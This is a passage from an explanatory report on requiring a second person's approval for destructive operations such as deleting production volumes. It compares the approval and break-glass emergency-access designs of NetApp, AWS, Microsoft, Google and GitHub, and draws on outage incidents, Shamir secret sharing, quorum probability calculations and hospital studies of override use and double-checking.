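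The threshold formula helps explain the difference. Only a few developers needed access to the load-balancer data, so approvals would be rare and take little time. There was also no obvious limit, comparable to a minimum capacity, that a program could check, but a colleague could ask why a maintenance process needed to touch production at all.

### Where the ratings fail

An operation's risk can change from one hour to the next. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, note that returning a program to an earlier version is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving new settings. Google gives its tools for AI agents labels such as "safe", "reversible" or "destructive", and a separate layer of rules accounts for the circumstances. These rules can, for example, forbid restarting a service everywhere at peak hours or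 require two people's approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues likewise assess the risk of each action when an agent proposes it, because diverting traffic away from a group of machines, for instance, may be low-risk on a normal day and high-risk when a region is at its busiest.

Circumstances can change between the check and the action. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this happened in October 2025. Programs at AWS regularly update the list of network addresses through which customers reach DynamoDB, a database service. Each program checks once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the one in use. One program ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it acted, and it replaced a new list with an old one. Another program, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that old list even though it was now in use. Customers in the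 affected region could not make new connections to DynamoDB for nearly three hours. A colleague's approval can also go out of date if the requester waits before acting on it.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. An engineer might delete a snapshot because the original volume still exists, and a colleague might later delete the volume, believing the snapshot still exists. An approver could reasonably accept either request. To catch this, the system has to check at the moment of deletion whether another copy remains. The same problem arises when many teams restart a few servers each. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google handles this with a central check that can stop different systems from restarting too much of production at once.

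Deletions that no person requests are the hardest to classify. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud, a group of virtual machines and their storage, for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 647,000 members. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the staff followed the company's control procedures but left one field blank. The system filled it with a default that nobody knew about, a one-year term followed by automatic deletion, and in May 2024 it deleted the private cloud. Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no warning.

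UniSuper (2024) said in a joint statement with Google that it had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion removed both. Google later clarified that the private cloud had spanned two zones of one region. UniSuper's backups in Google's separate storage service and with another provider survived, but restoring its systems took several days of round-the-clock work.

Requiring approval for deletions would not have helped, because nobody requested the deletion. The only human action was creating the private cloud, which would count as harmless under most classifications. An approver who checked the form would have had to know about the hidden default to catch the problem. Google retired the tool, corrected the automatic deletion and reviewed its other private clouds for the same fault.

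Soft delete can cover such cases if the storage system applies it to every deletion, whether a person or an automated process starts it. AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* explains that the bin also keeps items deleted by AWS's own automated services, if the items match one of the customer's retention rules.

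## How a request becomes an approved and executed action

If a company requires a second person to approve the deletion of a production volume, its systems must hold the engineer's command, show it to the right colleagues, count their approvals and run exactly the command they approved. If any of these steps is weak, an attacker or a hurried engineer can get around the rule.

ONTAP, the software on NetApp's storage machines, requires approval for deleting volumes themselves. NetApp's *Request execution of protected operations* gives an example in which an administrator enters the command to delete a volume called vol1. ONTAP first checks whether the administrator's ordinary permissions allow the deletion, because approval adds to those permissions and does not replace them. It then blocks the command and offers to create a request. After a colleague approves, the record reads:

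| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request number | 3 |
| Operation | Delete a volume |
| Target | vol1 on virtual server vs0 |
| Requested by | admin, at 13:32:03 |
| Approvals required | 1 |
| Deadline for approving | 14:32:03 |
| Approved by | admin2, at 13:35:36 |
| Deadline for running | 14:35:36 |
| Comment | None |

The administrator enters the command again and confirms it. ONTAP then moves the volume to a recovery queue, where it stays for 12 hours. If the colleague had vetoed the request, the administrator would have had to delete it and submit a new one.

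### What the request contains

An approver needs to know the command, the target and the reason. In NetApp's example, the approver can see that somebody wants to delete vol1 but not why, because the comment is optional. Many mistakes show up only when the approver compares the target with the reason. For example, an approver can easily reject "Delete vol1, the old test database" if vol1 holds customer records.

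A request's target can also be too broad. NetApp's *security multi-admin-verify commands*, a reference generated in July 2026, includes a sample volume-deletion request that specifies the server vs0 but no volume. Anyone who approves it agrees to the deletion of any volume on that server.

Requesters can easily invent a reason if the field accepts any text. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking for the number of a bug report, incident or customer case, which software can look up. The system can then reject a number that doesn't exist or a case unrelated to the data. For its more sensitive services, Google requires the requester to cite an ongoing production emergency. Someone using a stolen account must then cite a plausible emergency as well as get an approver to agree.

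### Whose answer counts

The system next notifies the eligible approvers, usually by email. AWS gives approvers 24 hours to respond (*Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*) and counts a missing response as a rejection (*How Multi-party approval works*). If silence counted as consent, an attacker could submit a request at the start of a holiday and wait.

The system also has to reject a requester's approval of their own request. ONTAP does this even if the requester belongs to the approval group. So if an operation needs two approvals and approvers also want to request it, the group needs at least three members. GitHub used to let a reviewer start a deployment and then approve it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced a setting to prevent this, but administrators have to turn it on.

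Products also differ in whether the requester counts as an approver. In ONTAP, a requirement of two approvals means two people besides the requester. In Workshop, from North Pole Security, the requester automatically counts as the first approver, so the same setting requires only one other person. A company that copied its setting from ONTAP to Workshop would have one fewer reviewer.

The requester and the approver must be different people, but the software only checks that they use different accounts. An engineer with an everyday account and a separate administrator account could request a deletion with one and approve it with the other. The company can prevent this by allowing each person only one account on the approver list and checking the list against its staff records.

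Someone who administers the login system doesn't need a second account, because they can reset a colleague's password and vote as that colleague. AWS (2026) addressed this in February by emailing a six-digit code to the approver's registered address before each vote. The approver has 10 minutes and three attempts to enter it. This helps only if the login administrator can't also read the approver's email. ONTAP has a rule that requires approval before anyone else changes an approver's password.

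### Running what the approvers saw

An approval is of little use if the requester can change the command afterwards. To prevent this, the executor can hold the original operation and run it as soon as enough people approve. In a team of five with a quorum of three, AWS runs the operation on the third approval. It uses the requester's permissions and checks that the requester still has them, so the operation does not run if the company removed them while the request was pending.

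In NetApp's example, the requester instead has to enter the command again, which gives them a chance to notice whether circumstances have changed. But unless the request names who may use the approval, NetApp lets any administrator with permission to delete volumes use it. Someone who stole such an administrator's account could delete only the approved volume, but could do it at the most damaging time.

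Matching a command to its approval by name can fail if the name comes to refer to something else. Suppose a colleague approves the deletion of vol1, which is empty, and the engineer then renames the volumes so that the one holding the customer database is called vol1. The command still matches the approval, but now deletes the database. According to NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP multi-admin verification*, customers have been able to require approval for renaming a volume since ONTAP 9.17.1. Matching on a permanent identifier that the system never reuses would avoid the problem.

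Scripts need a different check, because a requester could have a harmless script approved and then edit it. The system can record the approved script's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Before running the script, the executor computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one.

Google does something similar for the programs it deploys. Its build system issues a signed certificate that records the source code and the hashes of the finished program. Borg, the system that runs Google's programs, normally starts a job only if the job's code and settings meet the service's policy. By default, that policy requires both to have gone through Google's review process. Google also checks running jobs at least once a day, in case the policy has changed since they started.

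A matching hash doesn't guarantee that the script will do what the approver expected. A script that deletes every volume whose name starts with "old" may match three volumes when the approver reads it and thirty when it runs. For destructive work, it is safer to do a dry run first, put the resulting list of volumes in the request, and have the executor refuse to delete any others.

Approvals also have to expire. By default, ONTAP gives approvers an hour to respond and the requester another hour to run the command. Customers can set either period from one second to 14 days. With a long period, an engineer might get approval on Monday to delete vol1 and not use it. If a colleague deletes that volume under a separate request and another team creates a new vol1 on Wednesday, the engineer could still use the old approval to delete the new volume. For the same reason, the system should accept each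 approval only once. ONTAP gives executed requests a separate status.

The last step is the log entry, which should show who asked, who agreed, what ran and what happened. This log is needed even when the system keeps a list of requests. NetApp's *Manage MAV protected operation requests in ONTAP* warns that ONTAP may automatically overwrite or remove finished requests, and tells administrators to use the audit log to review old ones. The log also needs protection, because an intruder who can switch it off can hide later actions. ONTAP customers can require approval to change the audit settings or stop forwarding logs to another machine.

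### Protecting the rule and the list of approvers

Suppose deleting a volume needs two approvals from a list of five people. An attacker who can't persuade two of them might add two accounts to the list, lower the quorum to one, or edit the rule so that it no longer covers volumes. If one administrator can make any of these changes alone, that administrator can also delete the data alone, by making the change first and then deleting the volume. The list, the quorum and the rule therefore need at least as much protection as the data, though a company might classify them as harmless settings because changing them doesn't delete anything.

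ONTAP protects its approval feature with built-in rules that customers cannot remove. An administrator can turn the feature on alone, but needs approval to turn it off, change the approval groups or edit the rules. The exception is a recovery route through NetApp's support staff. AWS calls its approval teams "self-protecting". Once every invited approver has joined, any change to the membership or the quorum needs the team's approval.

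Setup is riskier because AWS requires no approval when an administrator first assigns a team to a backup vault, but the assigned team has to approve any later change. An attacker who acted before a team was assigned could assign one made up of their own accounts, and the company would then need the attacker's approval to remove it. AWS suggests an organisation-wide policy that allows only named teams.

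Exceptions to an approval rule can also let administrators bypass it. NetApp's *Manage multi-admin verification rules for protected operations in ONTAP* shows a rule that requires approval for deleting snapshots, except those whose names begin with "hourly", "daily" or "weekly". This is convenient because companies often delete these routine copies. But if renaming a snapshot doesn't need approval, an administrator can rename a valuable snapshot so that its name begins with "hourly", then delete it without approval. A company with this exception should therefore also require approval for renaming snapshots, which ONTAP allows.

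### What five systems protect

Products with similar names protect quite different things:

| System | What needs approval | What the approver agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| NetApp's multi-admin verification | Deleting volumes and snapshots, and many other storage commands | A command on specified targets |
| AWS's Multi-party approval | Reaching isolated backups for recovery, and a few other operations | One operation |
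| Microsoft's Resource Guard | Deleting backups or weakening their protection | A temporary role |
| Google's production access | Risky commands, or access to a production role | One command, or a temporary role |
| GitHub's deployment reviewers | Running a deployment job | One job |

The engineer in the volume example rents storage from AWS, but AWS's Multi-party approval can't protect that volume because it covers only a short, fixed list of operations, which doesn't include deleting a volume. For backups, it mainly controls who can access them for recovery. According to AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, the clean recovery account gets only an access point, through which the company can restore its backups but can't change or delete them. Other protected operations include removing that access and, in AWS's payment service, importing the root certificates that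 establish which other keys to trust.

A team in this system has between three and 20 approvers, and at least two must agree, according to AWS. The company can keep the team in a separate AWS organisation, so that an attacker who takes over the main one does not control the approvers' accounts. AWS also recommends using a different login provider for the approvers and having them confirm each request through another channel, such as a phone call. A company that wants approval for deleting volumes on AWS has to arrange it separately, for instance by removing engineers' own permission to delete them and routing deletions through a safe proxy.

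Microsoft's Resource Guard protects backups against deletion. It is the object in the Azure cloud on which a backup administrator must hold the temporary role described earlier. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* recommends granting only the narrow operator role, because some broader roles would let the administrator delete the guard.

The guard always covers attempts to remove its own protection or to turn off soft delete or other security features. Protection for other operations, including deleting backups and shortening their retention, is optional, so a company should check that nobody has excluded them. The company can also keep the guard in a separate tenant, which has its own directory of users and administrators. This is more work, but Microsoft rates it as the most secure arrangement. Even then, the guard covers only operations on backups, so an administrator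 can still delete the live database without asking anyone.

Google routes a wide range of administrative work through safe proxies. In one of its examples, an engineer stops a program in production by typing the usual command with a proxy's address in front. The proxy logs the call, checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group and waits for someone in a separate group of leads to approve. It then runs the command and returns the output. Outside emergencies, the production servers refuse administrative commands from anywhere else, so the engineer can't avoid the check by using a different tool.

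When the proxy's commands don't cover a task, an engineer can ask to join a production role temporarily. An eligible engineer gets the role's powers only after a colleague approves, and membership typically lasts less than a day. As of June 2024, Google said the proxies had largely removed the need for these grants. Nobody could get access to its most critical services alone, even in an emergency, except through a last-resort route for lockouts.

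Google also uses the phone check to protect against compromised workstations. The production service does not run a command until a separate service sends signed confirmation that the requester saw the command on the phone and accepted it. Giving each engineer a second, more secure computer would offer the same protection, but Barrett and colleagues found that people wanted much the same features on both machines, and that maintaining both was expensive.

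On GitHub, reviewers approve automated jobs that deploy software and might also alter or delete a production database. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the list of reviewers can include up to six people or teams, but one approval is always enough. By default, administrators can also bypass the review.

GitHub also withholds the passwords stored for an environment, such as production, until a reviewer approves the job. If the production password is stored only there, an engineer can't avoid review by writing a job that doesn't name the environment, because that job never receives the password. But an engineer who has a copy of the password on a laptop can connect to the database directly, without review.

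### Splitting a key between approvers

All these systems depend on software that counts approvals, so an attacker who can change that software can bypass the count. Cryptography can enforce a quorum without that software. Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* shows how to divide a secret among N people so that any M of them can reconstruct it, but any M − 1 learn nothing about it. In his example, any three executives could together produce a company's signature, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge it.

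The method hides the secret in a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general M points determine a polynomial of degree M − 1. For a quorum of three, the person setting up the scheme chooses

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where s is the secret and a and b are random. Each participant gets one point on the curve. The secret is the curve's height at x = 0, which no participant receives.

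The scheme uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. Take the prime 17, a secret of 7, and the random values a = 3 and b = 5. The five shares are:

| Participant (x) | 7 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 147 | 11 |

Any three participants can now find f(0). For the first three, the standard formula for fitting a curve through points reduces to

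s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7.

Participants 2, 3 and 4 get the same answer with different multipliers. They compute 6f(2) − 8f(3) + 3f(4) = 96 − 80 + 42 = 58, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

If only the first two participants cooperate, they know that s = f(3) − 3, again as a remainder. But f(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret. All 17 secrets remain equally likely, so the participants learn nothing about the secret from their two shares. They could try all 17 in this small example, but a real key has far too many possible values to try.

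Vault, a HashiCorp program that stores passwords and keys for other systems, encrypts its data with one key, encrypts that key with a "root key", and encrypts the root key with an "unseal key". By default, it uses Shamir's method to split the unseal key into five shares and requires three of them to reconstruct it, according to *HashiCorp Vault* (2026). After a restart, Vault can't read its own data until three shares are supplied. Someone who steals the disk can't read the data without them either.

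Requiring three of five key shares to unseal Vault is a strong way to enforce a quorum, but the shareholders approve access rather than a specific action. They open the whole store without seeing which passwords anyone will read or delete afterwards. From then on, Vault relies on ordinary permissions. The scheme also doesn't verify who holds each share, so one person who has collected three can unseal Vault alone. If three shares are lost, the remaining two can't unseal it.

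### How a quorum affects availability

Requiring more approvals makes an attack harder but also makes it more likely that a legitimate request will fail because too few approvers are available. If each of N approvers can respond in time with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching a quorum of M is

P = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N. With five approvers, each reachable with probability 0.6, the chance of finding at least three is

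10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

A quorum of two can also be met when exactly two people are reachable. This adds 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.230, which raises the probability to 91%, compared with 68% for a quorum of three.

These figures assume the requester is not one of the five. If the requester is one of them, only four people can approve, and the chances fall to 82% for a quorum of two and 48% for a quorum of three.

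A company can recover the lost availability by adding approvers, but each new account is another one an attacker might take over. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker controls enough accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each one:

| Quorum | Enough approvers are reachable | Attacker controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 23% |
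| 2 of 5 | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 8 | 95% | 0.58% |

On these assumptions, three of eight is better than two of five on both counts. The larger team takes more of people's time, and it may be hard to find eight people who understand the operation well enough to judge it.

The calculation is probably too optimistic in both columns, because neither absences nor break-ins are independent. Approvers in one office sleep at the same hours and take the same holidays, and the same attacker may compromise their similar computers. Choosing approvers in different time zones reduces overlapping absences, and having them approve on separate, hardened devices reduces the risk that one attacker compromises several of them.

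p also depends on the deadline. Someone who is unlikely to answer within ONTAP's default hour may well answer within AWS's 24 hours, but a longer deadline doesn't help an engineer who needs to act now. People also change jobs or stop reading the emails, so p can fall without anyone noticing. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (March 2026) announced test requests that let administrators check which approvers still respond.

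## Emergency access that bypasses the approval

An approval system can fail during an outage that an engineer needs its approval to repair. Suppose a company's storage system fills up at night, so its database can no longer save orders. The quickest fix is to delete an old volume, which requires approval. But every approver is asleep, or the program that notifies them keeps its own data on the full storage system.

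An approval rule can itself cause the emergency. Microsoft describes such a lockout in Entra, its login service, in its current guidance on emergency accounts. A company can require its top administrators to get approval each time they activate their powers. If it names no approvers, administrators whose powers are already active become the approvers. If there are none, nobody can approve the first activation, and the company can no longer administer its own accounts. Administrators can also be locked out if a login provider fails or a phone outage stops login codes from arriving.

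### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost both its network and its usual means of repairing it. According to Facebook (2021), the trouble began during routine maintenance on the backbone, the fibre-optic network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess available capacity shut down every connection. Facebook's software should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

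Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, then became unreachable. Facebook had set each server to stop advertising its location to the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres, since that normally meant its own connection was faulty. With the backbone gone, they all stopped at once. Users could no longer find Facebook's sites, and engineers lost many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate.

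The engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate one for controlling equipment when the main network fails. Facebook sent people to the sites, but it had made the buildings hard to enter and the machines hard to modify even from inside. Starting the secure access procedures took extra time. The outage began at around 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

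Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That reasonably justifies its locked buildings, but not the failure of the backup network along with the main one, which Facebook didn't explain. An emergency password would have been useless without a working connection, so a break-glass route needs its own network path and tools as well as its own login.

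### Who can act in an emergency

The simplest design lets one engineer bypass approval, and colleagues review the work afterwards. It is fast and works when nobody else is awake. But an attacker who takes over the engineer's account can also use it, and the data may be gone before the review. If the bypass is only an "emergency" button in the approval program, it also fails when that program is down.

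A company can instead require a second person's approval but let that person approve much broader access than usual, such as an hour of administrator rights. This stops an insider from acting alone, but the engineer can't get access if no approver answers.

Another option is to seal a powerful credential away, for instance in a safe, and use it only when the normal login or approval system has locked everyone out. An attacker who controls an engineer's computer can't reach it, nor can an AI agent running there. But fetching it takes time, and whoever opens the safe can act alone.

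A second person's approval may be worth more than usual in an emergency, even though time is short, because tired engineers hurrying to fix an unfamiliar fault make more mistakes, as GitLab's accident suggests. In the earlier example, approval saved an average of $1,000 per request when one deletion request in a thousand was wrong. If one in twenty is wrong during an emergency, the average saving rises to $50,000. If the outage costs $5,000 a minute, waiting up to ten minutes for an approver would be worthwhile.

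A company could let an engineer act alone only if nobody has answered the approval request within ten minutes. An attacker could also wait ten minutes, though the unanswered requests might wake somebody.

Small companies will need to bypass approval in emergencies more often. If each of five approvers has a 10% chance of responding at 3 a.m., the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A company with staff on duty in several time zones can nearly always find an approver.

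As of June 2024, Google still required a second person's approval, even in emergencies, for its most critical services, such as the systems that manage identities. It required the same for engineers opening a shell on a production machine, and recorded everything they typed and saw there.

During a lockout at Google, one person may open a shell without approval. The keys for this come from a separate, auditable process, and Google stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. It reserves them for situations in which requiring approval could leave nobody able to make repairs. A company that finds even this exception too risky could keep the keys in a safe with two locks and give the combinations to different people, which would require two people without relying on software.

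### Setting up and using emergency access

Few people should be able to use the emergency route. Barrett and colleagues would generally restrict it to the site reliability engineers responsible for the service. For emergency access to the network, they also recommend "panic rooms", locations with additional physical locks. Google normally doesn't trust a computer more because of its location, but in a panic room the physical locks make up for the missing software checks. Microsoft asks for a designated secure workstation.

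Microsoft recommends that a company have at least two emergency accounts that use a different login method from administrators' everyday accounts. If administrators normally confirm logins with a phone app, the emergency accounts can use hardware keys kept in fireproof safes in separate places. The accounts shouldn't depend on an outside login provider or on one employee's phone. The company should also exempt them from login rules that might block them, such as a rule that accepts only approved laptops.

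Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* exempts at least one account from multifactor login. The company's current guidance is safer because it makes multifactor login mandatory, and a hardware key meets that requirement without a phone signal.

Microsoft's usual arrangement is an emergency account that isn't assigned to any one person, so the login record alone doesn't identify who used it. A company using this arrangement would need to record who took the key from the safe. Microsoft also accepts separate emergency accounts for individual administrators, which show who acted and can be used remotely.

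Any login to an emergency account should alert other administrators. In Microsoft's sample settings, a single login triggers an alert at the highest severity. The alert gives colleagues a chance to interrupt a thief who needs hours to do damage, but they are unlikely to react in time to stop a single deletion command.

Recording the session helps only if reviewers can tell what happened. Barrett and colleagues warn that logging that an engineer opened a shell reveals almost nothing about what they did there, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many recording methods. Even a full transcript can be hard to follow, because some programs keep redrawing the screen and the reviewer has to replay the session. A narrow emergency command, such as one that only shuts down a service, leaves a much clearer record.

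Emergency powers should normally expire, as Google's temporary grants do. Microsoft makes an exception for emergency accounts, which keep their powers permanently, because an account that first had to activate its role could be blocked by the lockout it was meant to fix. Companies that use these accounts therefore have to control the credentials. *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* advises replacing them every 90 days and immediately after staff changes. Microsoft's current guidance adds that if a safe is used, its combination should be changed when someone who knows it leaves. Replacing a password after each use would also be sensible, since the person who used it may have kept a copy.

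Microsoft recommends establishing after each use of break-glass access whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then checking the logs to see whether the person did only what the situation justified. Google usually leaves reviews to the engineer's own team, which might go through the past week's break-glass uses at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when a colleague keeps opening something they don't need.

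Teammates may also be reluctant to accuse a friend, and an attacker who breaks into several teams may do too little in each to attract attention. Google therefore has a central group that looks for break-ins across the company. For the most critical services, a security team audits every temporary grant.

Reviewers also need to check each deletion before the deleted data is purged from the recycle bin. If the bin keeps deleted volumes for three days, reviewers who meet weekly may discover a wrong deletion too late to reverse it.

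Finally, staff have to practise. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes, to confirm that the right people can get to the accounts, that the accounts still work and that the alerts go off. Facebook had for years run "storm" drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These helped it restore services once the network was back in October 2021, when restarting everything at once could have overloaded electrical systems and crashed the services again. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone. In a useful drill, staff work without the network, login system and approval program they normally rely on.

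### When the bypass becomes routine

The best evidence on how people use a bypass comes from hospitals. Many patient-record systems let staff open a record they aren't normally authorised to see if they give a reason. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the reasons so uninformative, that nobody could feasibly check it for misuse.

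*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Reviewing 50,000 records at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years for one full-time employee. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated such audits and concluded that a large hospital could not check every override and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

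Portuguese law allows only a defined group of health professionals to see reports that contain genetic information. From May 2009, when anyone else tried to open such a report, a large hospital in Porto warned them about the law and the possible consequences and asked for a reason. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013) counted 5,608 of these attempts up to the end of 2012 in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*. Users went ahead in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up in 2,537 (45%).

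The 45% figure probably overstates how many people the warning deterred. In 93% of the abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline. The three people who bypassed the rule most often also often abandoned attempts. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some users closed the window and tried again. After the change, people outside the group made 84% of all successful accesses, the same share as before.

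When users went ahead, they claimed urgency in 40% of cases. In another 27%, they said they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. In the rest, they wrote their own reason, and in about half of these they said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. One frequent user claimed urgency for 134 of 137 accesses, while another claimed to belong to the group every time. Some of these users were probably doctors with a legitimate need whom the rule had left out. If so, the hospital should correct the list of authorised staff, since a sterner warning would only delay them.

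Hospitals also neglected the reviews that were supposed to justify this freedom. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014) describes an audit of four hospital trusts by Norway's Auditor General. The systems accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason for access. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, and the auditors thought that whether a trust discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance. At one trust, when an employee declared a need to see a record, the system also opened it to other staff for 24 hours.

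Hospital medicine cabinets are a closer parallel to multi-party approval. A pharmacist normally checks an order before a nurse takes out the drug, and an override skips that check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on automated cabinets, says many studies have explored the problem of unnecessarily frequent overrides. The causes included queues at the cabinets and confusion about when staff were allowed to override. One suggested remedy was for doctors to write prescriptions promptly, so that nurses had less reason to skip the check.

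Engineers may be more cautious about emergency access than hospital staff, who destroy nothing by opening a record and may have a patient waiting. But an engineer who has waited 40 minutes for a routine approval would also be tempted by an emergency route that takes one minute. Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become routine. When a particular task requires it, they take that as a sign that the team should build a safer command for that task.

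A company can also reduce the temptation to bypass approval by requiring it for fewer operations. The American Medical Association similarly advises health-care organisations to balance privacy against efficient work instead of applying break-the-glass restrictions universally. A production team with one or two bypasses a month can examine each one properly, whereas the Porto hospital averaged about 70 a month for one kind of report.

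### Allowing first and auditing afterwards

Some computer scientists have argued for granting access first and checking it later. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, objected that security systems rarely account for the risks of not granting access. Povey proposed an "optimistic" alternative that treats accesses as legitimate and relies on audit and recovery when they are not. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, similarly argued that too little access effectively denies service to people trying to do their jobs.

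The argument for bypassing approval is persuasive when refusing access can do more harm than allowing it unnecessarily. A doctor who can't see an unconscious patient's allergies might give a fatal drug, whereas viewing the record unnecessarily does less harm. The same reasoning favours letting an engineer shut down a service without approval if it is showing customers one another's data, because somebody can restart it.

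An audit can identify who deleted a database, but it cannot bring the data back. The prospect of an audit may deter an employee who wants to keep their job, but it does little to deter a thief using somebody else's account or an employee who has just been dismissed. Optimistic access, which is granted without prior approval and audited afterwards, therefore suits a deletion only if the company can also recover the data.

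The estimate that approval saves $50,000 per emergency request is based on a wrong deletion costing $2,000,000. If a recycle bin reduces that loss to $20,000, approval saves only $500, and the outage costs that much every six seconds. The engineer should then delete the volume immediately and let colleagues review the decision later. If there is no recycle bin or other copy, spending ten minutes looking for an approver is still worthwhile.

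An attacker who gained emergency access would try to empty the bin as well. A company could therefore let the on-call engineer shut down services, block access and move volumes to the bin, but not empty the bin, shorten its retention period or delete backups. Few emergencies require those last three powers. An engineer can disable a leaked encryption key without deleting it, and cut off access to exposed data without erasing it.

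The full storage system is a harder case because a volume in a recycle bin usually still takes up space. The engineer could add storage or move the old volume elsewhere. If neither is possible, permanently deleting the volume should still require a second person's approval.

Companies cannot restrict Microsoft's emergency accounts this way, because those accounts need top-level permissions to repair a lockout. To recover if someone misuses such an account, a company needs backups under a retention lock that even its top administrators cannot lift.

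## How often a second person catches an error

The estimates so far of what approval saves are based on a guess that approvers catch half of all wrong requests. The requester has normally checked the command already, so the approver has to catch mistakes that the requester missed. How often that happens depends partly on how careful the approver is and partly on whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

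### Two checkers who may share a mistake

Suppose two people check a command, and each misses an error with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². With m = 0.3, that is 9%.

In practice, an error that fools one person is more likely than average to fool the next. The correlation r measures this tendency, from 0 if the misses are independent to 1 if both people always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is then

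m² + r × m(1 − m)

To see why, suppose the second person copies the first person's verdict in a fraction r of cases and judges independently in the rest. Both then miss the error with probability r × m + (1 − r) × m², which rearranges to the same formula.

Under an approval rule, the requester is the first checker. Dividing the formula by m gives the chance that the approver also misses an error that got past the requester. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the approver's catch rate, which is the d in the earlier formula for whether approval is worth its cost:

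d = (1 − m)(1 − r)

With m = 0.3, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both people miss the error | Approver catches what the requester missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

If r is 0.5 and both people become twice as careful, m falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but the approver's catch rate rises only from 35% to 42.5%. Reducing r to 0.2 while m stays at 0.3 raises the catch rate to 56%. A company may therefore gain more from making the approver's check independent than from urging everyone to be more careful.

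Adding approvers helps little when r is high. If everyone copies the first person's verdict in half of all cases, three people together still miss about 16% of errors, and adding more people cannot bring that rate below 15%.

The requester and the approver often miss the same error because they are looking at the same screen. If a console labels the wrong server as the standby, both will believe it. Colleagues can also share an assumption, as GitLab's engineers might have done. An approver who knows the requester is careful may only glance at the command.

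### Double checks in hospitals

Medicine has the best evidence on second checks, because many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and other details separately. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for instance by saying "this is 5 mg of morphine" while holding out the syringe. An approver who reads "Delete vol1, the old test database" is also primed.

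In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double checks or how faithfully nurses performed them. They rated only three as good, and only two of those compared error rates.

One of the two was an observational study of 1,058 doses in Finland. Nurses double-checked 81% of the doses, and the odds of an error were 56% lower for those doses. However, the checks were not assigned at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways.

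In the other, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug while 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. Among pairs who had to double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. All of the double-checking pairs caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. But the double-checking pairs were handling insulin and the others a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whether or not they have to double-check it. The study was also small, so the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance.

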